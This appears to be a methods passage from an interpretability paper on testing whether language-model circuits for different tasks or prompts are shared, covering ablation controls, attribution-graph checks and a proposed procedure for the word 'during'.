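A control set of latents drawn at random from the whole dictionary would consist almost entirely of latents that are inactive on the task, and ablating an inactive latent does nothing. Li and Subramani therefore drew theirs from latents that had received a score on at least one prompt. Even so, random latents will usually have much less influence than those in the circuit, which makes this control easy to beat. Birardi and Paulo's second control, which matches total influence, is harder to beat. Using both would help separate the effect of removing these particular latents from the effect of removing influential latents in general.

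The model must also be able to do the task. In the latent experiment, Gemma-2-2B evaluated only 51% of Boolean expressions correctly, about the same as guessing. Ablation could hardly lower that accuracy, so it couldn't show whether another task used the same circuit.

Setting units to zero is another arbitrary choice, because zero may be an unusual value for them. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments using average values instead of zero for heads, MLP blocks and neurons. The average specificity gap for neurons rose from 29.4 to 36.1 points, and their conclusions didn't change.

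They split the heads and MLP blocks in each pair of circuits into units common to both and units that only one task has, to find out which cause the damage. Ablating the common units did the most damage on every task except addition. After ablating the units that only addition has, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% of theirs. For the remaining tasks, ablating the supposedly exclusive units harmed other tasks about as much as the task they belonged to, or more.

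Every task may need the common units, in which case two tasks can depend on them without using the same algorithm. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads gave the marker at the beginning of the text 7.9 times as much attention as the rest of the prompt.

If ablating task A's circuit harms task B but not an unrelated task C, general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Even then, the model might use the shared units in a different order or for different purposes in A and B. For example, the same "Texas" latents could help the model name both the state's capital and its governor, although the next step must differ.

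Ablating A's circuit without harming B is good evidence of separate mechanisms only if the ablation removed what A uses. It should at least harm A. Even then, task B may have a backup for the missing units or receive the same information through the reconstruction error.

### Comparing the model's response with the graph

An attribution graph predicts what will happen when an experimenter changes one of its nodes. Some of these predictions are almost certain to come true. With attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of latent A on latent B is a product of known vectors, so suppressing A is bound to reduce B's input. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, the real test is to suppress A and look at C.

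To test predictions more broadly, they ablated every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how much each later latent changed. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72 between these changes and the influence shown in the graph, so connections with more influence tended to have larger effects. This is encouraging, but it leaves about half of the variation in the rankings unexplained. The influence scores also have no sign, so the test doesn't show whether the graph correctly separates excitation from suppression.

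The local replacement model predicts a perturbation's effects less accurately in more distant layers, because it drifts further from the original model over those layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger CLTs did not solve this, and that the largest were slightly less faithful. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine scores. If a perturbation's effects many layers later differ between two prompts, the difference could therefore come from the replacement model's errors rather than from a difference in mechanism.

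The addition prompt 36+59 shows that a graph can correctly predict which path an intervention will change, even when a simple reading of it doesn't predict the exact answer. Suppressing the latents for the final digit of either number disrupted the path that computes the final digit of the sum, and left the path for its approximate size mostly intact. When the experimenters suppressed the latents for the 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added the 9 to itself. When they suppressed those for the 9, adding the 6 to itself would have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

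Predictions that an intervention will have little or no effect are also useful. In the Michael Jordan graph, the "sport" latents and the "Michael Jordan" latents lead to "basketball" by parallel paths. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller effect on the other group. If another prompt activated the same two groups, but suppressing one turned off the other, the two prompts' circuits would have the same nodes but different connections.

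A CLT latent writes to several layers, so the experimenter also has to decide at which layers to intervene. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and chose the one with the largest effect. When comparing two prompts, it would be fairer to choose the range on one and use it unchanged on the other. Birardi and Paulo let attention change during their interventions instead of fixing it, which makes it less likely that the set-up guaranteed a successful result.

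### Applying the checks to "during"

Suppose a model continues both "Food was rationed in Britain" and "The patient lost a lot of blood" with "during". The latent overlap is 0.25, and a researcher claims that the two prompts use different circuits to produce the word. The original "during" test can't confirm or rule this out, because it showed only that no latent fires on all twelve prompts. The procedure below is a proposal, and no one has reported running it.

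The researcher would first write many prompts about wars and many about surgery, and set some aside for testing. They would also need prompts that lead to an unrelated word, such as "because". An overlap of 0.25 between a war prompt and a surgery prompt is no evidence of a difference if two war prompts overlap by only 0.27, but it needs explaining if two war prompts overlap by 0.80.

The next step is to group the latents by role and compare the groups and their connections. Matching groups with matching connections would support one mechanism, while a group that matters on the war prompts but has no counterpart on the surgery prompts would support two. The result could depend on how broad the labels are. "Historical period" and "medical procedure" look different, but both would fit under "something that lasts for a while". The researcher should report the overlap with both narrow and broad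 labels, and treat the question as undecided if the result changes between them.

To compare the latents' effects, the researcher could take a surgery prompt, switch off its "say 'during'" latents and activate those from a war prompt. If they adjust the strength so that the new latents raise the score of "during" by the same amount, the model will probably still say "during", whatever the mechanism. The researcher learns more from changes in later latents, in the scores of rival words such as "in" and "after", and in the text that follows. If these stay the same, the latents are interchangeable and the last step is probably shared. If the model now continues the surgery prompt with "during the war", the two sets of latents carry different information.

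That difference still wouldn't prove two mechanisms for "during". The war latent could combine an ordinary "during" feature with a war feature, as a latent for "the" in machine learning text may combine a word and a topic. Swapping the corresponding latents for "after" would help test this. If that swap shifts the continuation towards war in the same way, the context and the word probably contribute separately, which supports a shared "during" step.

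The researcher would then repeat the comparison with other dictionaries and with neurons, using $r$ to put the results on one scale. A consistently high $r$ would support one mechanism, while a consistently low $r$ would support two only if the latents also failed the swap test. If $r$ were high in some dictionaries and low in others, the overlap would not be good evidence for either conclusion.

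In cross-ablation, the researcher would ablate the circuit for the war prompts and count how often the model still produces the expected word. The numbers below are invented to show how to read the result.

| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | One mechanism | Two mechanisms | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| War prompts | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Surgery prompts | 55 | 10 | 55 |
| "Because" prompts | 10 | 10 | 50 |
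| Surgery prompts, matched control | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the ablation harms everything, the question remains undecided, because the war and surgery prompts may share only general-purpose parts. The researcher should also ablate the surgery circuit and test the war prompts, since the effect can be much stronger in one direction than the other.

The last check tests whether both prompts reach the word by the same route. Suppose the graphs show "war" latents on one prompt and "surgery" latents on the other, and both excite latents for "a time expression comes next", which excite "say 'during'". The researcher would suppress the "war" latents on the first prompt and the "surgery" latents on the second, let attention change, and see whether "say 'during'" weakens. They would then repeat this while holding the "time expression" latents at their normal values. If "say 'during'" recovers on both prompts,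 both routes pass through this step, which supports one mechanism from that point on. If it recovers on only one prompt, the other prompt has a route that bypasses this step, or the dictionary has missed part of the step.

The results could also be mixed. The "say 'during'" latents might be interchangeable even though the model uses two different mechanisms to compute that the word is needed. The researcher's claim would then be wrong about the last step but right about the earlier steps, and a single overlap score for the whole circuit would average over this difference.
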